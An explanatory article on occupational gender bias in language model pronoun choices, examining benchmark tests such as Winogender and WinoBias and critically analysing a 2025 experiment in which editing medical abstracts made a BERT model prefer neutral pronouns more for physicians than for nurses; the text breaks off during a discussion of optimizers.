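# Occupation word frequency and gendered pronouns in language models

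## How pronoun tests and word counts work

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict words from a large collection of text. Much of that text refers to people by their jobs and then by a pronoun, so the model learns which pronouns tend to go with "nurse" and which with "surgeon". Researchers call it occupational gender bias when a model applies such a pattern to people whose gender the text doesn't specify. They measure this bias with short sentences that contain an occupation word (a noun that names a job) and either a pronoun or a gap where a pronoun should go.

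A model's choice of pronoun for an occupation may depend on how often the occupation word occurs in its training data. In *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, Schaefer and Roberts (2025) trained a small model on medical abstracts in which they had made the pronouns for occupations gender-neutral. The model then preferred neutral pronouns in every test sentence about a physician, the occupation they had edited most, but in only 30% of those about a nurse, the least edited of the five they tested. Frequency is a plausible explanation for this difference, but whether it is the right one depends on what the test measures and what is counted as "frequency".

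### Three tasks

Pronoun resolution means deciding which person in a text a pronoun refers to. Often the sentence contains enough information to decide. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" must refer to the physician, because grammar would require "himself" for the secretary. The answer is the same if "her" replaces "him".

In some test sentences, the pronoun could refer to either person. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, asked models who was late in "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". The only fully correct reply is that the sentence is ambiguous, but a model that picks the nurse hasn't misread it. The evidence of bias comes from comparing answers when the pronoun changes and the occupations swap places. If a model answers "the nurse" for "she" and "the doctor" for "he", no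 matter who phoned whom, it is relying on the stereotype.

Pronoun prediction requires a model to choose a word rather than identify a person. One of Schaefer and Roberts's test sentences concerns a physician who can now "carry a mobile computer with ___ all the time". The pronoun can only refer to the physician, but it is much less clear which pronoun would be correct. A tester could mark the model's choice against the original author's word, which is how training scores predictions. By that rule, "them" would be wrong throughout the test, because Schaefer and Roberts picked sentences that originally contained gendered pronouns. They instead scored the model by its neutral pronoun rate, the percentage of sentences in which it preferred "they", "them" or "their".

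Preferring a neutral pronoun is a standard the testers chose, since nothing in the sentence about the computer makes "them" true and "him" false. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2021) provides part of the case for that choice. English pronouns do not map one-to-one onto people's genders, and a system that assumes everyone is "he" or "she" will misdescribe people who use neither. This is a better argument for having "they" available than for preferring it everywhere. Schaefer and Roberts themselves point to an abstract about the relationship between a female surgeon and her partner, where "their" would make the subject of the sentence unclear. A neutral pronoun rate of 30% therefore does not mean the model made errors in the other 70% of sentences, where it preferred a grammatical pronoun that the testers had decided against.

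### How a model fills the gap

A masked language model, such as Google's BERT, is trained to predict words hidden from a passage, using the words on both sides of each gap. It assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the hidden word. A left-to-right model, the kind behind most chat assistants, predicts each word from only the words before it. With either kind, a tester can compare the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" at the same point in a text.

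The right way to test a model's pronoun choice depends on whether the occupation comes before or after the pronoun. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) compares BERT's probabilities for "he" and "she" in 51 sentence structures, each ending with one of 60 occupations. BERT can use the occupation to predict the pronoun even though it comes after the gap. A left-to-right model would have to produce the pronoun before the occupation appeared, so a tester would instead compare the probability of the whole sentence with "he" to that of the whole sentence with "she". The test doesn't include "they", so it can't be used to compute a neutral pronoun rate.

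Turning probabilities into a percentage also loses information. Suppose a model gives "they" a probability of 0.31 and "she" 0.30. The sentence counts as a success for the neutral pronoun, but it would count as a failure if the two figures were swapped. Two occupations can therefore have very different rates because of small differences in probability, if the pronouns are nearly tied in many sentences.

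### Winogender, WinoBias and the stereotype gap

The two standard tests of occupational bias in pronoun resolution both date from 2018. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced Winogender, a set of 120 sentence templates covering 60 occupations. (Coreference resolution is the task of working out which phrases refer to the same thing.) Each template has an occupation, a second person and a pronoun. One pair begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though" and continues either "she knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic, or "she was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. Changing "she" to "he" or "they" should not change either answer. The templates produce 720 sentences, and online workers gave the intended answer 94.9% of the time.

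The software of the time did much worse. Rudinger and colleagues tested three systems on sentence pairs that differed only in "he" versus "she". A rule-based system changed its answer in 68% of pairs, a statistical one in 28% and a neural one in 13%. Neutral pronouns caused a separate problem, because models do not treat "they" on equal terms with "he" and "she". The pronoun refers to the occupation in half the templates, so a perfect system would link each pronoun to the occupation half the time. The neural system did this for 87% of male pronouns, 80% of female ones and 36% of neutral ones. Rudinger and colleagues suspect that the figure for "they" is low because the word can also be plural.

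Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built WinoBias at about the same time, with 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations. Working out whom the pronoun refers to in a Type 1 sentence takes knowledge of the world, as in "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients." In a Type 2 sentence, such as one about a secretary calling a physician, grammar is enough. Zhao and colleagues used US labour statistics to decide which answers match a stereotype. Women made up 38% of physicians and 90% of nurses in those figures, so linking "he" to a physician counts as stereotypical and linking "she" to one as anti-stereotypical.

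The stereotype gap is accuracy on sentences that match the stereotype minus accuracy on those that go against it. For the neural system that Zhao and colleagues tested, the Type 1 F1 scores were 76.0 and 49.4, a gap of 26.6 points. F1 is a measure out of 100 that penalises both wrong links and missed ones. The gap averaged 21.1 points across three systems and both sentence types. A system that guessed at random would have a gap of zero, so a zero gap does not show that a system is accurate.

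Some researchers report the ratio of the error rates instead of the difference, and the choice can reverse a conclusion. Kotek and colleagues cite a WinoBias test by Kapoor and Narayanan in which GPT-3.5 got 34% of the anti-stereotypical questions and 12% of the stereotypical ones wrong, compared with 26% and 8% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was less biased by the difference (18 points, against 22 for GPT-3.5) but more biased by the ratio (3.2, against 2.8). The training data for both models probably included the WinoBias sentences, which makes either measure hard to interpret.

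Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy called counterfactual data augmentation, which adds or substitutes copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped. If a corpus has 100 sentences about nurses, 90 with "she" and 10 with "he", adding a swapped copy of each gives 100 of both. The result is equally balanced whether the corpus started with 100 such sentences or 100,000. When Zhao and colleagues combined this swapping with placeholders for people's names and with word representations from which other researchers had removed gender associations, the neural system's Type 1 gap fell from 26.6 points to 1.1. Schaefer and Roberts instead replaced some of the gendered pronouns with a third pronoun, which did not balance "he" and "she".

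*WINOPRON* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) found several faults in Winogender. Earlier users had treated its pronoun forms as equivalent, but 89 templates had a subject pronoun such as "he", 27 had a possessive such as "his" and only 4 had an object pronoun such as "him". About 17% of the templates needed rewording to work with singular "they" ("he was", but "they were"). Some pairs differed before the pronoun as well as after it, which could let systems use shortcuts, and there were typing errors. The replacement dataset, WinoPron, has 360 templates, 120 for each grammatical form. All nine systems tested scored lower on it than on Winogender, by about 10 points on average. Part of that drop presumably comes from the larger share of object pronouns, which are harder. One of the best models resolved 94.3% of subject pronouns but 81.9% of object pronouns.

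Gautam and colleagues suggest that pronoun frequency is partly responsible, because "him" occurs about half as often as "he" or "his" in large training corpora. This is separate from the frequency of the occupation. They also found that a model's bias can differ between forms of the same pronoun. One model linked "them" to "manager" too often and "their" to "manager" too rarely. Schaefer and Roberts's test pools these forms, so two occupations could get different rates partly because their sentences use different forms.

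The main finding of 2018 still holds after these corrections, because WinoBias reached it with separately written sentences. Small differences between pronouns on the original Winogender are less reliable, especially those involving "they".

### When a name overrides the stereotype

Kotek and colleagues worried that newer models had memorised the published tests, so they wrote 15 new ambiguous sentence patterns. Each pattern had four versions, with the two occupations in either order and either "he" or "she" as the pronoun. They tested each version three times on each of four models released in 2023. Only 5% of the answers mentioned the ambiguity. In the rest, the models chose one person. When the pronoun was "she", they were on average 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation as the male one. When it was "he", they were 3.4 times as likely to choose the stereotypically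 male one.

Kotek and colleagues then added names. For example, in a sentence where Mary, the doctor, phones John, the nurse, because "she" was late, the name indicates that "she" is the doctor, even though the stereotype would suggest the nurse. Half the items had this conflict. The four models followed the name in 97% to 99% of answers.

A model may have learned a strong association between an occupation and a gender, but that association need not control its output unless the sentence offers no other hint of gender. A name can outweigh the association without removing it. Pronoun prediction for an unnamed nurse or physician is close to the worst case, because the occupation word is often the only hint of gender in the sentence. This makes the test sensitive to what a model has absorbed from its training text, but the results are a poor guide to how the model will treat a nurse called John.

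### Three meanings of "frequency"

Corpus frequency is how often an occupation word occurs in the whole training text. Edit count is how many training examples for that occupation had their pronouns changed. Gender share is the proportion of the occupation's gendered co-occurrences that are female (or male), regardless of how many there are. Two words co-occur when they appear in the same sentence or document. An occupation can rank high on one of these measures and low on another, as in this table of invented figures.

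| Occupation | Corpus frequency | Edit count | Gender share (female) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 8,000 | 40 | 70% |
| Pilot | 5,000 | 300 | 10% |
| Baker | 1,000 | 120 | 90% |

The librarian ranks first by corpus frequency, the pilot by edit count and the baker by gender share. The librarian's edit count can be low because a text can mention librarians constantly but seldom refer back to one as "he" or "she", and an editor can change only the pronouns that are there. If a model trained on this text used "they" most readily for pilots, that would fit the pilot's high edit count and low female share but not the ranking by corpus frequency, even though a careless writer could call all three columns "frequency".

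The share of an occupation word's mentions that are female can differ from women's share of the job. Rudinger and colleagues used an older resource, compiled from web news, that estimates which nouns and pronouns refer to the same person. It counts 9.2% of the mentions of "doctor" as female and 5.18% of the mentions of "manager", although women held 38.5% of managers' jobs in the US. None of the three systems they tested treated any manager as female. These percentages don't measure how often the word "manager" occurs.

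Simpler counts do not check whom a gendered word refers to. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) counts gendered mentions using a list of female words that includes "she", "her", "mother", "widow" and "queen". If such a count looks only for words that appear together, a passage about a male nurse and his patient's mother adds to the female count for "nurse". Schaefer and Roberts's editing also left in gendered words that did not refer to the worker, since they deliberately kept every pronoun that referred to a patient.

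Low corpus frequency can also distort gender share. If "machinist" occurs only three times in a corpus, each time with "he", its male share is 100%. Rudinger and colleagues warn that statistical systems can become overconfident about a pairing of occupation and pronoun when the occupation is rare in the training data. This mechanism is plausible and would make rare words more biased, but they did not test it. They compared the systems' bias with gender shares and employment figures, not with how often each occupation occurred.

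### Is "nurse" a rare word?

Schaefer and Roberts give a "frequency" of 298 for "physician" and 64 for "nurse". They describe these figures inconsistently, but the numbers fit the 1,400 abstracts they edited far better than the full training set of 379,000, because it would be very odd for that many medical abstracts to contain "nurse" only 64 times. If the figures do come from the edited abstracts, they are close to edit counts and don't show whether "nurse" was the rarer word even in the medical data.

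It is also unclear how often each occupation word appears in general English. This matters because the model started from a version of BERT trained on general text, so it already had an association for each occupation before it was trained on any medical abstracts. In everyday English, "physician" is rather formal and "doctor" covers most of its uses, so there is little reason to expect "nurse" to be rarer than "physician", though this is a guess about usage rather than a count.

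Public word lists could settle both halves of the question. Norvig's *Natural Language Corpus Data* gives counts for the third of a million most frequent words in a trillion-word collection of web text. *Frequency lists*, from UCREL, a language research centre at Lancaster University, gives rates per million words of spoken and written British English. For medical writing, the National Library of Medicine publishes counts of words and short phrases from MEDLINE, the database that supplied Schaefer and Roberts's abstracts. The 2025 edition covers 38.2 million documents and 5.7 billion words, but it can't replace a count of the 1965–1980 abstracts, because the use of job titles may have changed since then. A raw count of "nurse" would also include the verb and miss the plural, so the fairest comparison for general English is probably UCREL's list of nouns, which groups the forms of each word.

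## The PubMed experiment: physician at 100%, nurse at 30%

The figures for physicians and nurses come from a single experiment, which Schaefer and Roberts published in August 2025 at BioNLP, a workshop on biomedical language processing. They wanted to show that editing a model's training text could make its pronouns more inclusive. The comparison between occupations was a by-product, covered in a five-row table and a paragraph on limitations. The design therefore suits the question about editing much better than the question about word frequency.

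### Editing the abstracts

The text came from MEDLINE, the database behind the PubMed search engine. Schaefer and Roberts searched about 29 million abstracts, published between 1965 and mid-2018, for gendered pronouns such as "him", "her" and "himself". They found 687,000, counting every occurrence, so fewer than 3% of the abstracts can contain one. In a random sample of 500 pronouns that two people labelled by hand, only 24 referred to occupations, while 323 referred to patients or trial participants and 115 to named individuals.

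To find the relevant pronouns automatically, the researchers used Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's most advanced language model. They marked one pronoun in an abstract and prompted Llama to identify its antecedent, the noun phrase it refers to. On this task, called pronoun resolution, Llama agreed with the human labels 98.8% of the time. They then had it classify the antecedent as a patient, an occupation, a named individual, an author of the abstract, an animal or something else. They checked this second step on 250 pronouns, using a list of job titles to find enough relevant cases. The reported accuracy figures imply that Llama correctly identified 94 of the 97 occupations and mislabeled one other antecedent as an occupation.

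Two of the labelling rules left gendered pronouns in place. The "patient" label covered anyone who took part in a study, and it overrode every other label because a patient's sex can matter medically. If a nurse volunteered for a trial, she was labelled a patient, and "she" stayed in the abstract. Pronouns for named people also stayed, as in "Dr. Mora and his staff". If researchers of the period studied nurses more often than they studied physicians, the edited text would still have linked nurses to "she" in many places. Schaefer and Roberts don't report how many such pronouns remained for each occupation.

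A program then replaced the pronouns that referred to occupations. In a sentence about the reluctance of "the surgeon to spend most of his time performing abortions", it changed "his" to "their". It also changed some wording that already covered both women and men, such as "he or she" after "any physician", which became "they".

### Two new models, four results

Schaefer and Roberts applied this procedure to 379,000 abstracts from 1965–1980, because they expected older texts to contain more singular gendered pronouns. They changed 1,400 abstracts, or 0.4% of the total. They then trained two models, both starting from BERT-Base, the smaller standard version of BERT, for three passes through the abstracts. They trained 1965BERT on the original text and MOBERT (short for "Modern Occupational Bias Elimination with Refined Training") on the version with the 1,400 edited abstracts. This is a good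 comparison because the training text was otherwise identical.

The test used 50 sentences from abstracts published after 1980, ten for each of the five occupations that appeared most often in the edits. Schaefer and Roberts replaced the gendered pronoun in each sentence with a gap and had the model fill it with a male, female or neutral form. They also ran the test on BERT-Base itself and on PubMedBERT, a medical model from Microsoft.

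| Model | Training text | Neutral pronoun rate | Sentences out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | General text | 40% | 20 |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed abstracts | 20% | 10 |
| 1965BERT | General text, then the original 1965–1980 abstracts | 4% | 2 |
| MOBERT | General text, then the edited 1965–1980 abstracts | 70% | 35 |

The difference between 1965BERT and MOBERT is far too large to come from the choice of test sentences. Changing 0.4% of the abstracts could have such an effect because medical abstracts seldom refer back to a worker with a pronoun. If Llama missed cases as rarely as it did in the check, the 1,400 abstracts contained nearly all the relevant examples in the training text.

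Each edit removed an example of "he" or "she" and added an example of "they". It isn't clear how much each change contributed, because Schaefer and Roberts didn't train a model on a version with those sentences deleted. BERT-Base, which had no extra training on the old abstracts, already preferred a neutral pronoun in 40% of the sentences. Deletion alone might therefore have prevented much of the fall to 4%, though it probably wouldn't have produced a rate of 70%.

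The 40% for BERT-Base may also overstate how well it handles "they" for one person. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) describes a test of whether a classifier could separate singular from plural "they" using BERT's representations. This was harder than separating "he" from plural "they". When BERT-Base predicted "them" for the physician carrying a mobile computer, the plural uses of "them" common in general text may have influenced the prediction.

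Comparing 1965BERT with PubMedBERT, which scored 20%, reveals little about how the older abstracts affected 1965BERT. Schaefer and Roberts describe PubMedBERT as a model trained on top of BERT-Base, but Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) explain in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* that they trained it from scratch on 14 million PubMed abstracts, with no general text. They downloaded those abstracts in February 2020, and the test sentences came from abstracts published no later than 2018, so PubMedBERT had probably seen many of those sentences with their original gendered pronouns. The gap between physicians and nurses does not depend on PubMedBERT.

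### The five occupations

For MOBERT alone, Schaefer and Roberts also give the rate for each occupation.

| Occupation | Reported "frequency" | Neutral pronoun rate | Sentences out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 298 | 100% | 10 |
| Surgeon | 135 | 100% | 10 |
| Doctor | 89 | 70% | 7 |
| Practitioner | 68 | 60% | 6 |
| Nurse | 64 | 30% | 3 |

They describe the "frequency" column in two incompatible ways. In the results section, they say they searched the 1,400 edited abstracts for the occupation words that occurred most often "in relevant antecedents", which would make the figures close to edit counts. In the limitations section, they call the same figures frequencies in "the 379,000 modified abstracts", although they modified only 1,400.

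The results section is much more likely to be right, because the five figures add up to only 654. The figures are still approximate edit counts. An abstract that uses three pronouns for the same physician could add either one or three to the total, and Schaefer and Roberts don't say which.

The rates don't quite match the overall result either. At ten sentences per occupation, they add up to 36 neutral choices out of 50, or 72%, while the overall figure for MOBERT is 70%. The difference is one sentence, so it doesn't affect any of the conclusions.

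### The case for frequency

Schaefer and Roberts suggest that the occupations differed because MOBERT saw some of them with neutral pronouns more often than others, and so formed stronger associations between those occupations and neutral pronouns. A masked language model learns from the words that appear together, and in the edited abstracts "physician" appeared with neutral pronouns far more often than "nurse" did.

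This explanation has more support than they spell out. In standard BERT training, the model has to predict 15% of the words in each pass. If Schaefer and Roberts kept this setting and each count represents one edited pronoun, MOBERT would have had to predict a neutral pronoun about 134 times for a physician and about 29 times for a nurse over three passes. The additional training for physicians probably made a difference.

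The result for 1965BERT also rules out the possibility that the physician sentences already favored "they" before the edits. 1965BERT chose a neutral pronoun in only two of 50 sentences, so it can't have done so in more than two of the ten for any one occupation. MOBERT's rate was therefore at least 80 points higher than 1965BERT's for physicians and at most 30 points higher for nurses. The edits had a much larger effect on the pronouns for physicians than for nurses.

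### How well the counts fit the rates

The rates rank the occupations in the same order as the counts, except that physician and surgeon tie at 100%. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, is 0.97 instead of 1 because of that tie. Randomly assigning the five rates to the occupations would produce a match this close one time in 60.

Schaefer and Roberts write that frequency "correlated strongly" with the rate, but they give no coefficient. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, is 0.73. The p-value is 0.16, which means that unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in six. A straight line isn't a very sensible model here, because "physician" has more than twice the count of "surgeon" but can't have a rate above 100%. Using the logarithm of the count, so that each doubling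 has the same weight, raises the correlation to 0.84 and lowers the p-value to 0.08. Five occupations are too few to show more than that the pattern matches what an effect of frequency would produce.

Comparing pairs of occupations gives a clearer answer, at least for the extremes. MOBERT chose a neutral pronoun in ten of ten sentences about physicians and three of ten about nurses. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.003 for this difference. Five occupations make ten pairs, and multiplying the p-value by ten to correct for that many comparisons gives 0.03, still below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The figures are identical for surgeon and nurse. None of the other eight pairs has a p-value below 0.05, even without the correction.

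Practitioner and nurse are the most interesting of those eight pairs because their counts are almost the same (68 and 64), but their rates are 60% and 30%. Six out of ten against three out of ten gives a p-value of 0.37, so the true rates could easily be equal. If the difference is real, something other than the count must be causing most of it, because four edits could hardly change the rate by 30 points. That would count against the frequency explanation. To detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, Schaefer and Roberts would have needed about 40 sentences per occupation.

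Ten sentences per word are too few to measure any of the rates precisely. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the usual formula for error bars works badly on small tests of language models. For a score of ten out of ten, such as physician's, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The 95% Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 72% to 100% for physician and surgeon, from 40% to 89% for doctor, from 31% to 83% for practitioner and from 11% to 60% for nurse.

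Even these ranges may be too narrow, since they assume the ten sentences are independent. Bowyer and colleagues warn about tests with groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. Several sentences from the same abstract would cause the same problem, and Schaefer and Roberts don't report how many abstracts their 50 sentences came from.

### One training run of each model

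These calculations account only for chance in the choice of sentences. A model's results also depend on random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and which words the model has to predict in each pass. Schaefer and Roberts trained one 1965BERT and one MOBERT, so we can't tell how much the five rates would change if they trained the models again.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) gives some idea of how large such changes can be. It introduced 25 BERT models that differed only in the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on the Winogender sentences hardly varied, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points, but their occupational bias varied widely. The correlation between a model's bias for each of 60 occupations and official US employment figures ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with just one of these models could have concluded that BERT barely reflects the gender balance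 of jobs or that it reflects it closely, depending on which one it was.

1965BERT and MOBERT probably differ less from run to run than those 25 models, because both started from the same pretrained BERT-Base. But both also inherited whatever BERT-Base had already learned about nurses, and another BERT might have learned something different.

Another experiment in *The MultiBERTs* gives more reason to trust the main effect of editing. Continuing to train the models on text with randomly swapped male and female pronouns reduced the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, and it helped in most of the 25 cases. MOBERT's overall rise is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one run, though the differences between individual occupations could more easily be.

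The p-value of 0.003 for physicians and nurses probably overstates the evidence because it leaves out variation between training runs. Leaving out a source of chance made a large difference when the same work compared adding swapped text at the end of training with using it from the beginning. The p-value was 0.005 when the calculation allowed only for differences between training runs, but 0.13 when it also allowed for the limited set of occupations.

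Writing a longer test may be more urgent than repeating the training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes and found large variation in gender-bias scores. They suspect that most of this variation came from unreliable tests, including tests with too few or poorly written items, rather than from real differences in bias. A test with ten sentences per occupation may be unreliable too. Writing several hundred more sentences would also be much cheaper than training several more models.

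### Nurse is also the occupation most associated with women

Even if the gap between physicians and nurses is real, the edit count may not be the cause. "Nurse" had the fewest edits of the five, but it is also the only one with a strong female association.

Language models reproduce the association consistently. *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* describes a test in which four chat models wrote roughly 6,000 stories about nurses, doctors and surgeons. Nurses were "she" in 98% to 100% of each model's stories, but the share varied much more between models for doctors (50% to 84%) and surgeons (36% to 80%). These models are much newer than BERT-Base and were trained differently, so their percentages don't apply to it.

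If BERT-Base already strongly preferred "she" after "nurse", it would have taken more edits to make "they" the most likely pronoun. With 64 edits each, "nurse" might then end up with a lower rate than "physician". 1965BERT's low overall rate doesn't show whether this happened, because it shows only that "they" was seldom the most likely pronoun for any occupation, not how far behind it was. "Their" might have been just behind "his" for physicians and far behind "her" for nurses.

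There is some evidence that BERT-type models retain such associations. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT model and gave it short sentences such as the Dutch for "She is a plumber". The pronoun often failed to shift the model's internal representation of the occupation towards "female". This result applies only partly to nurses, because the model typically defaulted to male and the test examined representations rather than pronoun choices. Still, if "she" in the same sentence often can't change how a model represents a plumber, a few dozen edited abstracts plausibly left much of the association between "nurse" and "she" intact.

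The other four rows of the table are the best evidence against a purely stereotype-based explanation. None of those occupations has a strong female association, yet their rates also follow the counts. MOBERT chose a neutral pronoun in all 20 sentences about physicians and surgeons but in only 13 of the 20 about doctors and practitioners (Fisher's test, p = 0.008), and the stereotype about nurses can't explain that difference. The p-value overstates the evidence, however, because the occupations were grouped this way after the results were known.

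The words also differ in more than frequency. "Doctor" is the everyday word, so BERT-Base may have had a firmer association for it than for "physician". "Practitioner" can refer to a general practitioner or a nurse practitioner, and Schaefer and Roberts don't explain how they counted the phrase "nurse practitioner". If it contributed to the counts or test sentences for "practitioner", the comparison between practitioner and nurse doesn't fully separate the two occupations.

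Schaefer and Roberts don't give rates by occupation for BERT-Base, PubMedBERT or 1965BERT. A low rate for nurses in BERT-Base would suggest that the gap existed before anyone edited an abstract. They also don't report which pronouns MOBERT chose in the seven nurse sentences where it didn't choose a neutral one. If it chose "she" or "her", a strong prior association between nurses and women is a good explanation, but if it chose "he" or "his", the female stereotype is probably not why it didn't choose "they".

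A better test would vary the number of edits while keeping the occupation the same. For example, Schaefer and Roberts could have restored the original pronouns in most of the physician sentences, leaving 64 edits, the same number as for nurses. The restored sentences would link physicians to "he" again, so a second version should delete them instead. If the rate for physicians fell to around 30% even with the sentences deleted, the number of edits would be a good explanation for the nurse result. If it stayed near 100%, the count of 64 would not be what held nurses back, and the prior association would become the leading suspect. (Edits to other occupations might also be raising the rate for physicians, which the existing test can't detect because it includes only occupations with edits.)

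### What was in the test sentences

The sentences could account for part of the gap. Schaefer and Roberts write that they took all 50 from their "initial annotated corpus of 500 abstracts". But that random sample had only 24 pronouns that referred to occupations, which seems too few to supply ten sentences for each of five jobs. They may have used the second sample, which had 97, or unlabelled sentences elsewhere in the same abstracts. (The column headings in the table describing the two samples also seem to be swapped.) Without knowing the source, one can't judge whether the nurse and physician sentences are alike apart from the job title.

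A neutral pronoun would be ungrammatical before "was" or "has", so a competent language model should avoid it when either word follows the gap. The two test sentences that Schaefer and Roberts print don't have this problem, because their gaps take "their" and "them". But if several of the nurse sentences had gaps such as "when ___ was on duty", the rate for nurses would be low because of the grammar of those sentences rather than the occupation.

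A sentence may also contain a second pronoun. If it mentions a nurse, "her" patients and what "she" told them, and the tester replaces "she" with a gap, the remaining "her" makes "she" the natural choice, whatever the model has learned about nurses in general. Schaefer and Roberts don't explain whether they excluded such sentences. In a set of ten, three awkward sentences would account for the whole difference between practitioner and nurse.

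MOBERT only fills gaps where pronouns belong, although the name Schaefer and Roberts give their measure, "pronoun replacement accuracy", could suggest that it finds gendered pronouns in a text and replaces them. Llama identified whom each pronoun referred to, and the 98.8% figure is for Llama. The 30% for nurses measures pronoun prediction, so MOBERT might still resolve pronouns for nurses perfectly well.

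### Two versions of the explanation

The first version of the paper, a preprint from January 2025, has the same numbers but not the co-occurrence explanation. Schaefer and Roberts wrote instead that more exposure to "gendered language associated with a particular occupation" made the model better at neutralising its pronouns. Taken literally, this can't be right, because 1965BERT had plenty of exposure to gendered language and preferred a neutral pronoun in just 4% of the sentences.

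In the published version, Schaefer and Roberts attribute the effect to exposure to the neutralised text instead. That makes much more sense, but they added no experiment to support it. They also claim in the revision that the counts came from all 379,000 abstracts, where the preprint referred only to "the dataset". In both versions, they recommend a wider range of occupations and a better balance between male- and female-dominated ones. That would help separate the effect of the count from that of the stereotype, provided the two groups had similar numbers of edits.

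### Related experiments

There doesn't appear to be a published replication or follow-up of the MOBERT experiment. The closest independent work is earlier. In *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) further trained three language models on text in which they had replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones and gendered pronouns with forms of singular "they". Gender stereotyping fell overall, but the best result depended on the type of model and the number of passes through the text. This supports the main claim about editing, but it also suggests that the rates for MOBERT, after three passes with one type of model, may not hold in general.

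*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) reports a second test of the GPT-2 versions of these models. GPT-2 is an early left-to-right model from OpenAI. After the training on edited text, singular "they" was much more likely than "he" or "she", even when the earlier noun made the person's gender clear. But masculine terms were still the most likely continuation after a neutral noun, contrary to the aim of the training. A high rate for "they" may therefore reflect a general tendency to use the word, with some of the old associations still in place. The same may be true of MOBERT's 100% for physicians, since Schaefer and Roberts didn't test for other kinds of association.

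*GenWriter* (Soundararajan and Delany, 2025) rewrote biographies to remove clues to a person's gender. Its method reduced the measured bias more for nurses (89%) than for surgeons (62%). Rewriting with a language model alone reduced it by 44% and 12% respectively. These percentages can't be compared with MOBERT's, because the method changed the biographies themselves and no model had to unlearn an association. But a strong female association evidently doesn't make "nurse" harder to neutralise by every method. If it was an obstacle for MOBERT, the reason must be how training on edited text changes a model that already has that association.

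## How training turns word counts into pronoun predictions

Training changes a model through many small corrections, so a single edited sentence shifts a prediction only slightly. Whether 64 edits are enough for "nurse" depends on how much each one shifts the prediction and how large a shift is needed.

### From a gap to a correction

Suppose the training text contains "The nurse said she was tired" and the training program hides "she". BERT first looks up a vector (a list of 768 numbers in BERT-Base) for each visible word and for the marker that fills the gap. These vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the other positions into the gap's vector, which gradually comes to reflect "nurse", "was" and "tired". BERT then compares the result with a stored vector for every word in its vocabulary, which gives each word a score, s. A formula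 called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(word) = e^s(word) / (the sum of e^s over the whole vocabulary)

The error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the hidden word. If the model assigns 0.80 to "she" and 0.10 to "he", the loss is 0.22 when the hidden word is "she" and 2.30 when it is "he".

Editing this sentence would teach the model little about nurses. In the neutral version, "The nurse said they were tired", the model can predict "they" from "were", which can't follow "he" or "she". Schaefer and Roberts don't explain whether their program corrected verbs to agree with "they". A possessive is more informative, because "her" and "their" both fit in "The nurse finished ___ shift".

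Suppose BERT gives "her" a probability of 0.80 in that sentence, "his" 0.10 and "their" 0.04, with 0.06 for other words. If the edited text has "their", the loss is 3.22. Training then raises the score of "their" in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability. So the increase for "their" is proportional to 0.96, and the decreases for "her" and "his" are proportional to 0.80 and 0.10. A small number called the learning rate scales all of these changes.

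Training pushes "their" up less as its probability rises, so the first few edits for an occupation have more effect than the last few. The last 100 of the 298 edits for physicians probably had little effect.

A strong association with "her" means that "their" starts further behind, but it doesn't weaken the push. In a simplified case with only two pronouns and one adjustable score for each, if "her" starts out 20 times as likely as "their", bringing them level takes about 2.2 times as many examples as it would if "her" were only 3 times as likely. The prior association therefore matters, but less than the difference in the odds might suggest.

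### Which parameters change

BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Only 768 of them make up the vector for "nurse". The pronouns have vectors of their own, which BERT uses in every sentence where they could appear. Most of the other parameters are in the layers, which process all sentences. (A rare job title such as "phlebotomist" doesn't even have its own vector, because BERT splits words that aren't in its vocabulary into pieces.)

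Training on an edited sentence about a physician changes the vector for "physician", the layers and the pronoun vectors. If nearly all the learning took place in the vector for "physician", only the edits for that occupation would affect its pronoun rate. If it took place in the layers and the pronoun vectors, the 298 physician edits would also raise the neutral pronoun rate for nurses. Either kind of learning would lower the loss, because the model could learn that "their" goes with physicians or with workers in medical abstracts generally. The differences between MOBERT's five rates are consistent with some word-specific learning, but if much of the learning was shared, an occupation's own count can't fully explain its rate.

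The optimizer, the rule that converts errors into parameter changes, also affects how far a rare word falls behind. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav et al., 2024) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, the optimizer used to train the original BERT. In the paper's simplest example, each class of item has its own parameter, and each step of gradient descent removes a fixed fraction of the class's remaining error, proportional to how often the class occurs.

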